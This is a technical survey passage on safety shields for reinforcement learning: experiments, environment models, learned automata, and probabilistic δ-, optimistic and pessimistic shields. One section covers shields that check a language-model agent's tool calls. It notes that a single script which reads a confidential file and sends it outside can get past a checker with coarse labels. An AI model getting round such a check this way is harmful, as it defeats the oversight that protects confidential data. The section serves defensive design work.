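Convergence alone does not show how good the final policy is. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a sufficiently permissive safety filter does not lower the return an agent can eventually achieve while staying safe. This is because such a filter never changes the behaviour of the best safe policy, so that policy remains available. Any policy run through the filter behaves safely, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy.

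This result compares shielded agents only with safe ones. An unsafe policy may still earn more reward, and a shield built from a coarse abstraction may block safe actions that the best policy needs. The theorem also requires the same filter to stay on the learned policy after training.

### The 2018 experiments

In a 2018 conference paper, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a driving task, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank.

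In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. One grid had 9 by 9 cells, with walls and four bombs, and the robot could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The other had 15 by 9 cells and an opponent circling its centre. The robot used tabular Q-learning. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards. Shielded robots tended to learn faster, partly because they could update several actions at once.

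On the larger grid, the robot found the best path only when it submitted ranked lists of three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones. With a single action or with penalties, it settled on a worse path. Penalties produced the best results on the quadrotor benchmark, though, so whether to penalize rejected actions seems to depend on the task and the algorithm. On the smaller grid, a shielded robot with penalties and ranked lists reached the highest reward, but an unshielded robot with a large penalty did not.

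In the driving task, the agent used deep Q-learning with eight possible headings. It received the car's position and direction, while the shield required only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Only the unshielded car crashed, and the shielded car learned faster, even without penalties for rejected actions.

In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced this deadline and prevented the submarine from surfacing without divers while it had enough oxygen. The agent learned from screen images, but the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations, but it did not change the agent's performance or speed up its learning.

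In the tank experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues made energy use depend on the water level, with several local minima where a small change in either direction increases consumption. They tested Q-learning and SARSA, a related on-policy algorithm. Both found an optimal policy with and without a shield, but the shielded versions took significantly less time.

### Newer evidence on speed and reward

Könighofer and colleagues attribute the faster learning to sample efficiency, which is how much an agent learns from a given number of steps. A shielded agent spends fewer steps in dangerous parts of the environment and more in safe parts. This helps especially when rewards are sparse, because an agent that keeps crashing may rarely reach the goal.

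In one experiment, a delivery drone must avoid buildings and a second drone. The shield treats the second drone as actively trying to cause a collision. In results averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward to the shielded agent, which never collided and converged in a fraction of the time.

Pranger and Könighofer ran two further tests in 2026 with MiniGridSafe, their collection of grid worlds, again averaging over five runs. Both tests compared ordinary PPO with masked PPO using a preemptive shield. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. On each tile it had a fixed 0.1 probability of slipping, either north or south depending on the tile. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava.

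Two shields, with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, allowed an action only if the probability of eventually reaching the lava stayed within the threshold, assuming the agent behaved as safely as possible afterwards. With either shield, the agent achieved high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

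In the second test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The shield used a threshold of 0 and assumed worst-case behaviour by the adversary. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned an effective way to avoid capture and earned little reward. Unlike the drone demonstration, this test showed a lasting gap in performance. The shield's model matched the environment in both tests, so neither test shows what happens when the model is wrong. The current tool is also limited to small state spaces.

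Krasowski and colleagues extended the evidence to continuous control. Unshielded agents kept violating the safety rules even after training converged, but none of the provably safe agents did. The safe agents also performed better at the start and converged about as fast or faster. When interventions were penalized, both the replacement and projection agents earned more reward on the quadrotor task than the average unshielded agent.

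Without penalties, replacement outperformed projection and masking on average and intervened less often. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the program without a solution, and several corrections in a row could leave very few safe actions. The comparison is less informative about masking in general, because the continuous version required the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the full set. Masking is simpler with a finite list of actions, and Krasowski and colleagues report that it performed well in that setting.

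### When a shield slows learning or blocks the best route

A second drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues shows that an overly cautious shield can lengthen an agent's route. Wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell, and the shields limited the risk of a crash within 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. The two shields that tolerated some risk allowed a route between the buildings but kept the drone slightly farther from the walls. The zero-risk shield forced the drone to fly all the way around them.

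This detour was the longest route and lowered the final reward. Agents with a small risk allowance learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with the zero-risk shield, but they had more accidents than the zero-risk agent.

A shield can slow learning even when it leaves the best route open. Könighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalise to new situations. A restrictive shield removes this experience and may prevent thorough exploration. Krasowski and colleagues also note that unshielded agents may learn more about how the environment behaves. In their example, an overly conservative safety check leaves a car standing at the side of the road forever.

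### What happens without the shield

When a shield enforces part of the task, the agent's reward function can be simpler, which Könighofer and colleagues count as an advantage. But the agent may never learn that part. It never tries forbidden actions behind a preemptive shield, so its value estimates for them are untested. If the shield is post-posed, the agent may even learn to choose forbidden actions, because the shield replaced them with good ones during training. High reward during shielded training is therefore no evidence that the policy is safe without the shield.

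The intervention rate, the share of steps in which the shield changes the agent's action, partly indicates how much the agent depends on the shield. In the quadrotor benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, agents trained with penalties had the lowest intervention rates under both replacement and projection, so they relied less on correction. However, a low rate does not guarantee that the remaining unsafe choices are harmless.

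A policy trained without a shield is not necessarily safe on its own either. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks. One was Particle World, in which an agent moves towards a target in two dimensions while avoiding obstacles. From these agents they selected the five best, which reached the target in 91% to 97% of trials and had no collisions in 100 random trials. Formal verification, which checks every possible input instead of a sample, still found unsafe behaviour in all five. In further measurements, their collision rates were 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and zero with one. The shield changed between 5% and 11% of the actions.

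### Running cost and selective activation

Most of the agents' actions in Particle World needed no correction, but the shield had to check every one. Corsi and colleagues found that this multiplied computing time by 31 to 40 compared with unshielded agents. In their other task, Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way through an unknown area using local sensors, and the shield multiplied computing time by 4.4 to 4.8.

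These factors do not apply to every shield. Corsi and colleagues used 1,000 LTL formulas per task and shields that reason about continuous inputs, whereas a small finite shield can look up its answer in a table. The amount of computation also depends on how the shield intervenes. According to Krasowski and colleagues, checking a finite list of actions takes time proportional to its length, while using a failsafe action can avoid computing the whole safe set.

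To reduce computation, Corsi and colleagues activate the shield only for inputs where they cannot prove the network safe. They first divide the possible inputs into regions and sample to estimate where the network behaves safely. The verification tool Marabou then checks the regions that appear safe and reclassifies any in which it finds a counterexample. In Particle World, this left about 60,000 small unsafe regions on average, too many to search quickly at every step.

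The method therefore merges unsafe regions into larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary. During operation, the software checks whether the current input lies in one of these regions and activates the shield if it does. Outside these regions, the proof already shows that the network's choice is safe.

In Particle World, the shield was active for 29% to 45% of steps, and computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the unshielded agents. In Mapless Navigation, the shield was active for 1.3% to 62% of steps, and computing time fell to between 1.5 and 3.6 times that of the unshielded agents. But Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou check there to save time, so those results have only a probabilistic guarantee.

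For Particle World, verifying each network took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours on a computing cluster. This only has to be done once if the network stays the same, but further training changes the network and invalidates the proof. The method therefore suits finished policies better than agents that are still learning, which would need the shield active at every step.

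## The environment model a shield depends on

A shield guarantees its specification only if every run of the real environment is also a run of the abstraction. Extra runs in the abstraction only make the shield stricter. Software can compute the shield but cannot check this condition, so engineers have to establish it themselves or accept a weaker guarantee.

### The formal condition

Alshiekh and colleagues state the condition in terms of the abstraction's initial state m₀, its safe states M⁺, its transition function δₘ and the observer function f, which assigns a label to every real state. As the environment passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and the agent takes actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, the automaton reads the run step by step:

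mᵢ₊₁ = δₘ(mᵢ, f(sᵢ), aᵢ)

The automaton is an abstraction of the environment if mᵢ lies in M⁺ at every step i of every run the environment can produce. Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that, from every state in M⁺, some continuation stays in M⁺ forever, so the automaton rejects an impossible run as early as it can.

Many real states can share one label, so a finite automaton can describe an environment that has infinitely many states or that engineers know only roughly. The definition contains no probabilities, so the abstraction must include an event that happens once in a million steps just as it must include a common one.

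A single recorded run that leaves M⁺ proves that an automaton fails the condition, but no finite number of runs can prove that it meets it, because the next run may leave M⁺. Engineers therefore need other grounds for trusting an abstraction, such as the physics of a pump or the top speed of a vehicle.

### Models that are too coarse or incomplete

Suppose a warehouse robot moves along an aisle with cells 1 to 5, and a staircase begins at cell 6. At each step the robot can wait in place or drive forward one cell. The specification is G ¬stairs. If the model has one state per cell, the shield allows driving forward in cells 1 to 4 and forbids it in cell 5.

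An engineer might simplify the model to two zones, "far" for cells 1 to 3 and "near" for cells 4 and 5. Driving forward from "far" leads to "far" or "near", and driving forward from "near" leads to "near" or the stairs. Every real run is also a run of this model, so the guarantee holds. But the model does not distinguish cell 4 from cell 5, so the shield has to forbid driving forward in both. The robot can therefore never deliver anything to cell 5, although it could do so safely.

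Suppose the floor is sometimes wet and the robot can slide two cells instead of one. The model with one state per cell omits this behaviour, so its shield lets the robot drive forward in cell 4, from which a slide takes it onto the stairs. The two-zone model happens to include the slide. A slide from the far zone ends no further than cell 5, which is in the near zone, and the model already allows for driving forward from the near zone to lead to the stairs. A coarse model restricts the agent more, but it can also cover behaviour that its designers did not anticipate.

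### Behaviour outside the model

A behaviour missing from the environment model can disable a shield even if the behaviour itself is harmless. If the robot drives forward in cell 2 and slides to cell 4, the automaton with one state per cell has no matching transition and enters its error state. In the safety game, the agent has won once this state is reached, whatever it does next, so the shield allows every action from then on, including driving forward in cell 5.

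Alshiekh and colleagues note that reaching this state in the field proves the abstraction wrong, so engineers can use it as an alarm and program a response. In their 2025 overview, Könighofer and colleagues call for a fallback when a run leaves the winning region, such as braking, landing or allowing only the safest available action. The robot in the aisle could likewise wait until someone has corrected the model. However, the alarm comes too late if the robot slides from cell 4 onto the stairs, because the model error and the violation happen in the same step.

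### Models written by hand

The original method relies on people who know the environment well enough to write the abstraction by hand. If the abstraction is correct, the full guarantee holds from the first step of training.

A hand-written model can be very simple when the environment leaves a wide margin for error. In the driving task of Alshiekh and colleagues, the car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by at most 7.5 degrees. The only information the shield receives is which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. This is enough because a car heading straight for a wall needs 12 steps to turn parallel to it and gets less than 25 pixels closer in that time.

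Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. They argue that a model is unavoidable whenever the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment, because the shield needs information about which actions are unsafe. If an engineer doesn't supply that information, the agent has to learn it from experience, which may include the accidents the shield was meant to prevent.

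### How the number of states grows

Computing a shield may be infeasible even when the environment is known perfectly, because each variable that matters for safety multiplies the number of states. For example, a drone on a grid of 100 cells with 20 battery levels has 2,000 possible states, and tracking whether each of five gates is open raises this to 2,000 × 2⁵ = 64,000.

Other moving agents add far more. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, consider one agent under the shield's control and m others on a map with a set V of locations. A state records the location of every agent, the moves each of them has already planned, and whose turn it is. Leaving out the planned moves, this gives

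|V|^(m+1) × (m + 1)

states. On a map with 100 locations, one other agent leads to 100² × 2 = 20,000 states, three lead to 400 million, and four lead to 50 billion. The 2025 overview puts the reach of current methods at billions of states, so on this map the fourth opponent takes the model past the limit.

If leaving out features irrelevant to safety does not shrink the model enough, engineers can analyse each opponent separately. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues describe an earlier shield for a game with four opponents. Its designers computed the risks for one opponent and combined the results during the game. Computing the risks only 10 steps ahead still took about six hours on a laptop. Combining separate results can also miss dangers that several opponents create together. In a corridor, for example, the agent can escape one opponent by turning back, but not two approaching from opposite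 ends.

When several agents need shields and each observes only part of the situation, most verification problems are undecidable, according to the 2025 overview, which means no program can solve every case. Shields for several agents still exist, in both centralised and decentralised versions.

### Analysing only the next few steps

An agent visits only a tiny fraction of the states in a large model. The online shielding of Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues therefore analyses the near future while the agent is running. They tested it on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors and has to eat five apples before the other does. A snake that collides loses. Because a snake can choose a direction only at corners and crossings, the software can use the time in between:

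1. When the agent's snake enters a corridor, the software works out every position in which the other snake could be by the time the agent reaches the next crossing.
2. From each of these situations, it follows all possible moves for another h steps.
3. For each corridor the agent could take next, it computes the lowest probability of a collision that the agent can still achieve after taking it.
4. It blocks the corridors whose risk is too high compared with the safest one.

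If the other snake reaches a crossing first and turns, the software repeats the calculation with that choice known.

The method needs a map and a model of how the other snake chooses its corridors. It never builds the complete MDP, but its guarantee covers only the next h steps. If a dead end is 20 cells long and h is 15, the shield may let the snake enter and detect the danger only when the snake can no longer turn back. The shield always allows the safest corridor, so the agent never runs out of moves, but even that corridor can be dangerous.

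Calculation time grew exponentially with h. Every calculation took less than a second for h up to 17. At h = 20, the average was still below a second, but the worst case was about 3 seconds, and near h = 30 the average exceeded 10 seconds. This would be too slow for Snake but might suit factory robots, whose tasks can take minutes. The length of the snakes hardly affected the time, although the number of possible game situations grows exponentially with that length.

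With h = 15, the shielded agent never lost through a collision during training and went on to win about 96% of its games, compared with about 54% for the unshielded agent. These figures come from one map and one kind of opponent, whose behaviour the software could model.

### Grids over continuous states

Positions and speeds can take infinitely many values, so engineers can divide them into cells to obtain a finite abstraction. To be sound, the abstraction must contain a transition from one cell to another whenever some point in the first can lead to some point in the second.

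Suppose a cart drives forward 0.4 metres per step on a grid with cells 1 metre long. In the cell between 3 and 4 metres, a cart at 3.1 metres stays in the cell after one step, while a cart at 3.7 metres enters the next one. The abstraction must allow both outcomes. It therefore contains a run in which the cart enters a new cell at every step and advances five cells in five steps, although the real cart covers only 2 metres in that time. A shield built from this grid makes the cart stop much earlier than necessary.

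Smaller cells reduce the error. With cells of 10 centimetres, the cart always advances four cells, so the abstraction is exact. But this grid has ten times as many cells. A vehicle that moves in a plane has two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates, and dividing all four ten times more finely produces 10,000 times as many cells.

The guarantee still holds if someone has calculated where all the points in each cell can go. Trying out a few points per cell is easier but can miss a transition, as the model that omits the wet floor does. Könighofer and colleagues list several alternatives to a plain grid in their overview. One encloses all the states that a nonlinear system can reach in geometric shapes called zonotopes and corrects the agent's action if necessary. Another handles continuous time, and a third is the method of Rodríguez and colleagues for formulas about numbers. In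 theory, all of them require harder computation than finite models do.

### Automata learned during training

If nobody can write down a model, software can try to infer one from the agent's experience. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the agent starts without a model. The software records every sequence of actions and outcomes in a tree, where sequences with the same beginning share a branch. It then uses a variant of the established RPNI algorithm to merge points of the tree that seem to behave alike, which produces a finite automaton. The software combines this automaton with the specification to compute a shield, and repeats the whole process regularly as training continues.

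Merging lets the shield block actions that the agent has never tried. If two situations have produced the same outcomes so far and driving forward led to a crash in one of them, the shield forbids driving forward in both. But the original algorithm merges two situations unless the data contradict the merge, and early in training there is little data that could. The shield would therefore treat many harmless situations as dangerous and prevent the agent from exploring. Waga and colleagues instead merge two situations only if they share a sufficiently long sequence.

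Waga and colleagues also changed how the safety game treats missing transitions in the automaton. The automaton has no transition for an action the agent has never tried in a given situation, and the standard construction would block that action. They instead send it to a new state that counts as safe, so the shield allows an action unless there is evidence against it. This keeps exploration possible, but the agent usually has to experience a type of accident at least once before the shield can prevent it.

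Waga and colleagues prove that the shield keeps the specification once the learned automaton is an abstraction of the real system. The automaton eventually becomes one if the agent keeps exploring every action the shield allows and its episodes are long enough to cover all the states. The proof does not provide a way to detect when this has happened. It also requires that the agent's actions and the environment moves the software can observe fully determine the system's behaviour. The researchers removed other sources of randomness from their test tasks.

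The tests of dynamic shielding covered seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each. One was a racing game with simulated physics, in which the agent saw images and the shield received a simplified, discrete version of them. The shield was meant to keep the car from leaving the road and spinning without end, and it reduced the number of training episodes in which this happened by about 77%. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the average number of training episodes with an undesired event fell by only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623. Shielding lengthened a training run by up to about two and a half hours.

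The effect on the finished policies was mixed. The share of test episodes without undesired behaviour rose from 57% to 100% in a taxi task but fell from 80% to 73% in the grid world, probably because the shield had also blocked useful exploration there.

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, use a similar approach for environments with random behaviour. Their software learns an MDP by merging points of the tree when a statistical test finds no significant difference between them. Before learning, it removes everything irrelevant to safety from each recorded run. In their slippery grid worlds, it kept only the type of ground under the agent and which of the four neighbouring cells contained a pit. Every 1,000 episodes, the software learned a new model and computed a new shield, which blocked actions whose risk over the next two steps was too high.

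During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an untried action leaves the agent's situation unchanged, so the shield permits it whenever staying in that situation would be safe. For the final shield, they propose assuming instead that every untried action violates the specification. The agent can then no longer explore, but it also cannot enter a situation about which the model has no data.

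The experiments used three types of grid, each in eight sizes. In the first type, the direct route to the goal ran over slippery cells beside the pits. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest grids of this type. From the fourth size on, shielded agents did better on average and began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, half as many as unshielded agents needed. In the two largest grids, unshielded agents still failed to reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. In the second type, the pits were farther from the best routes, and the shield had hardly any effect on reward or accidents.

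Even in the first type, agents with and without a shield kept falling into pits at the start of training. Results with the shield also varied more from run to run. In the largest grid, some shielded agents still had many accidents at the end of training, possibly because their learned models had missed something relevant to safety.

### Learned dynamics with a recovery policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once: a task policy that tries to earn reward, and a backup policy that tries only to minimise the probability of ever violating the specification. Whenever the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates how likely a violation would be if the agent took that action and the backup policy then took over. If the risk is below a limit for that step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The task policy also records a value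 of zero for each rejected action. Rewards in this setting are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible value, and the task policy learns to stop proposing those actions.

The method accepts any safety property whose violations a finite automaton can recognise, which includes all safety properties in LTL. It has three modes, which differ in how the shield obtains the risk:

| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | When the guarantee applies |
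|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the start of training |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated by counting observed transitions | With high probability, once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough |
| Model-free | The risk itself, learned from experience without a transition model | In the limit, as the estimates converge |

In every mode, the backup policy must also be safe enough from the initial states. An untrained backup policy may not be, which is another reason the two learning modes give only weak guarantees at the start.

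For the model-based mode, Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how many visits are enough. The number for each pair of state and action grows in proportion to

(H/ε)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ).

Here H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε is the tolerated error in the risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With H = 10, ε = 0.01 and 100 states, the first two factors alone give 1,000² × 100 = 100 million visits per pair. This bound is conservative, and a shield may work well long before the agent reaches it. Until then, the evidence for the shield's safety comes from experiments rather than from the proof.

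Like online shielding, RECREG looks only a limited number of steps ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli state the assumption behind this, which is that if an action is too risky in the long run, the excessive risk must already show within H steps. Their example is a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop and will hit it within a bounded time. If a suitable H is unknown, they suggest raising H until the agent reaches the required level of safety.

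In small test environments, both modes that Goodall and Belardinelli compared with earlier methods reached the required safety probability in almost every case, with exceptions mainly in the larger environments. These results cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they do not show how many violations occurred while the agent was still learning. In a separate test, the exact mode kept a small Pac-Man agent safe with probability 0.997, against a requirement of 0.99. On a media-streaming task it reached 0.951 ± 0.009 against a requirement of 0.96, and Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the shortfall to measurement error.

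Another version of the shield handles environments with too many states to count. It uses DreamerV3, a learning system whose neural network predicts how a compressed description of the environment will develop. The shield uses this network to simulate several possible futures and counts how many contain a violation. In the submarine game Seaquest, one specification required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shielded agent earned more reward than the other methods in the comparison and rarely violated the rule. However, the guarantee carries over only if the network's predictions are accurate enough, and no simple visit count can establish this for a network.

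### Incomplete observations

So far, the shield has received a label that identifies the current state of its model. A real sensor may reveal less. Suppose the warehouse robot's sensor reports only "far" or "near", and its wheels sometimes spin, so driving forward moves it one cell or not at all. The robot starts in cell 3 and drives forward. If the sensor then reports "near", the robot must be in cell 4. After it drives forward again, it may be in cell 4 or cell 5, and the sensor reports "near" in both cases.

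A shield can handle this by tracking every cell the robot might be in and allowing an action only if it is safe from all of them. It would then forbid driving forward, because the robot might be in cell 5. The guarantee still holds, but the robot may wait in cell 4 unnecessarily. The computation also grows, because the shield has to consider sets of cells instead of single cells. An aisle with 20 cells has more than a million such sets.

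The standard model for an agent that receives only partial information about the state is the partially observable MDP. Könighofer and colleagues point out that computing policies for such models is hard and sometimes undecidable. Shields can avoid part of this difficulty because they do not need to find every safe action. Researchers have built conservative shields for non-trivial examples by allowing only actions they could show to be safe. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, a guarantee is possible in this setting if the engineers know the model's structure, meaning which transitions can occur.

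### Agents that act through software tools

A language-model assistant may use software tools to read files, send messages and change databases. Its environment includes the contents of remote servers and the reactions of the people it writes to. Nobody can list the states of that environment or the transitions between them, so the safety automaton is the only part of the shield that remains. A program can feed the assistant's tool calls into it one by one and refuse any call that would lead to the automaton's error state.

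For some rules, this is enough. Suppose the agent must never send anything outside the company after it has read a confidential file:

G(read_confidential → G ¬send_outside)

The automaton needs only two safe states, one for before the agent has read such a file and one for after. Only the agent's own calls can break the rule, and the agent can always refrain from sending, so every safe state is in the winning region. Checking one call at a time therefore gives the same protection as a full shield.

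Rules that depend on the environment's response are harder to enforce. Suppose an agent that locks a database must release the lock within three steps, but the release fails whenever the server is down. The checker allows the agent to lock the database because this call breaks no rule. If the server then stays down for three steps, no call can prevent the violation. A shield with a model of the server could have refused the lock. Without a model, the checker cannot plan ahead, so it cannot guarantee that the agent will always have a permitted action left.

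The labels are also less certain than the cells of a grid. An agent might run a script that reads a confidential file and sends it to an outside address in a single call. If the checker records that call only as "run script", it does not detect a violation. When a rule concerns the meaning of a message, such as whether it reveals a secret, another program has to classify the text, and its mistakes lead to mistakes by the checker.

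Learning the missing model from experience would be difficult. The methods of Waga and colleagues and Tappler and colleagues need a finite set of labels and thousands of episodes, some of which end in the violations the shield should prevent. It may be more practical to model only the part of the environment that a rule depends on. For the database rule, this could be a small automaton in which the server is either up or down and no outage lasts longer than two steps. A shield built from this automaton could safely allow the lock, because the agent could always release the lock by the third step. The guarantee would depend on whether outages really are that short.

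## Shields that allow a small probability of harm

An abstraction has to include even very rare events, so a classical shield, which allows no risk, can block almost every action. For example, if a delivery drone's motor has a tiny chance of failing on any flight, the shield keeps the drone on the ground.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested a classical shield in a small, slippery corridor with a pit. The shield allowed only 2% of the actions chosen by an agent that had learned to maximise reward.

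A less strict requirement limits the probability of harm, as in "the drone crashes with probability at most 1%". Such a limit leaves the agent more freedom than "the drone never crashes", but it is harder to enforce.

### The δ-shield

Probabilistic shields start from the minimal risk of each state, Vmin(s). This is the probability of ever reaching a bad state from s if the agent acts as safely as possible. It equals 1 in a bad state, and in every other state

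Vmin(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vmin(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. A program can approximate Vmin by starting with 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, then applying the equation repeatedly. Unlike the safety game, this calculation uses probabilities, so a rare failure adds only a little risk.

The risk of a single action is the average minimal risk of the states it can lead to:

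val(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vmin(s′).

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare this risk with that of the safest available action. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their δ-shield allows action a in state s if

δ · val(s, a) ≤ min over actions b of val(s, b).

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0, it allows every action. It always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one available. The shield looks up the risks in a table, so engineers can change δ while the agent runs. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ temporarily when the agent stops making progress.

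If the safest action carries no risk, the right-hand side is 0. For any positive δ, the shield then blocks every action that carries any risk, as a classical shield would. Heck and colleagues also tested an additive δ-shield, which avoids this by limiting the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield during 300 training games of Pac-Man. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without it. With four ghosts, it won none either way, although the shield still raised its average score. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which was not enough to stop several ghosts from surrounding the agent. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift's decisions only at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to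 71%.

### How small risks add up

The value val(s, a) is accurate only if the agent acts as safely as possible after taking action a. Jansen and colleagues point out that a series of bad choices can still make a violation likely.

A small MDP used by Heck and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose a robot must cross two halls and then a loading bay. Each hall has a shortcut, which wrecks the robot with probability 0.1, and a risk-free detour. The loading bay has no detour and also wrecks the robot with probability 0.1. The limit on total risk is 0.2.

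At the entrance to either hall, the minimal risk is 0.1, all of it from the loading bay. Taking the short cut raises the risk to

0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19.

With δ = 0.5, the short cut passes the test in both halls, because 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.095 is below 0.1. But a robot that takes both short cuts has a total risk of

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271,

which exceeds the limit. With ten halls instead of two, every short cut would still pass, and the total risk would be about 0.69.

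No other value of δ works in this example. If δ is above about 0.53, the shield blocks both short cuts and the total risk is 0.1, although the robot could safely have taken one, for a total of 0.19. Whether the second short cut is acceptable depends on whether the robot took the first, which the δ-shield does not record.

Jansen and colleagues also consider a more cautious test, which assumes the worst possible behaviour after each action and compares the resulting risk with a fixed limit. This test can leave the agent with no permitted action.

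### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues ask what the best possible shield could guarantee. In their framework, a policy may choose actions at random and take the past into account. A history records the states visited, the actions taken and the probability with which the agent chose each action. A shield is a function that takes the history and the policy's next choice, such as "short cut with probability 0.5", and returns the choice the agent will carry out.

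A policy is safe if, from the initial state, it reaches a bad state with probability at most ν, the chosen limit. A shield allows a policy if it never changes any of the policy's choices. There are two guarantees an engineer would want:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy is safe.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield allows every safe policy.

A classical shield provides both when the limit is 0. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some five-state MDP has no shield that provides both.

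For a limit of 0.5, the MDP amounts to a coin toss that sends a robot to a left room or a right room. In either room, the robot can stop, which is safe, or go, which leads to certain harm. Three policies matter for the proof:

| Policy | In the left room | In the right room | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Go | Stop | 0.5 |
| B | Stop | Go | 0.5 |
| C | Go | Go | 1 |

The proof has four steps:

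1. Suppose a shield has strong permissiveness. Policies A and B are safe, so the shield must leave both unchanged.
2. Now the robot follows policy C, and the coin sends it to the left room. The history and the choice to go are the same as under policy A. The shield receives no other information, so it must let the robot go.
3. If the coin sends the robot to the right room, the history and the choice are the same as under policy B. The shield must again let the robot go.
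4. The shield therefore never changes policy C, which has a risk of 1, so it does not have strong safety.

The same argument works for other limits if a random step comes before the coin toss. For a limit of 0.1, the robot could reach the coin toss with probability 0.2 and otherwise finish safely.

The limit is difficult to enforce because it applies to all possible runs together, while the shield observes only one. Whether going is acceptable in the left room depends on what the policy would have done in the right room. This problem does not arise with a limit of 0, because each run must then be safe by itself.

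### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield must therefore assume something about the choices it doesn't observe. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every other path. It adds up the incurred risk, which measures how much the agent's choices have raised the minimal risk so far:

Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − Vmin(sₖ)).

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, Pr(hₖ) is its probability, and dₖ is the agent's choice in state sₖ. Q(sₖ, dₖ) is the average of val(sₖ, a) over the actions in that choice. The shield allows a new choice if the sum, including it, is at most ν − Vmin(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. Otherwise, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

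The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on the paths it did not take. The risk in this worst case is Vmax(s₀), the highest that any policy can produce. The shield adds up how much safer the agent has been than in this worst case, and allows free choices once the sum reaches Vmax(s₀) − ν.

Suppose the robot takes the short cut in the first hall with probability 0.5 and the detour otherwise. If it then behaves as safely as possible, the total risk is 0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.145. This is below 0.2, so the optimistic shield allows the choice. If it then behaves as dangerously as possible, the total risk is 0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.2305. This is above 0.2, so the pessimistic shield makes the robot take the detour. After that detour, the total risk is at most 0.19, so even the pessimistic shield allows the second short cut.

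The optimistic shield lets this robot exceed its risk limit. The first choice adds 0.045 to the incurred risk, and taking the second short cut adds at most another 0.045, whichever way the robot went in the first hall. The sum of 0.09 is within the permitted 0.1, so the shield allows the second short cut on both paths, and the total risk is 0.2305. If the robot had chosen the first short cut with certainty, the shield would have blocked the second. The optimistic shield also fails in the coin-toss example, because entering one room adds 0.5 to the incurred risk, exactly the permitted amount. It therefore allows the robot to enter both rooms, while the pessimistic shield allows it to enter neither.

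Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield has strong permissiveness but only a weaker form of safety, in which the choices on any one run are consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield has strong safety but a weaker form of permissiveness, in which it intervenes only when the choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. A δ-shield can lack even these weaker guarantees.

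### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is stricter than safety requires. In the coin-toss example, a shield could allow the robot to go in the left room as long as it always makes the robot stop in the right room. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it has strong safety and would lose it by allowing any additional policy.

An MDP can have many saturated shields. In the coin-toss example, there is one for every number x from 0 to 1. That shield lets the robot go with probability at most x in the left room and at most 1 − x in the right room. The total risk is then at most 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5. The shield with x = 1 allows policy A but not policy B, and the shield with x = 0 does the reverse.

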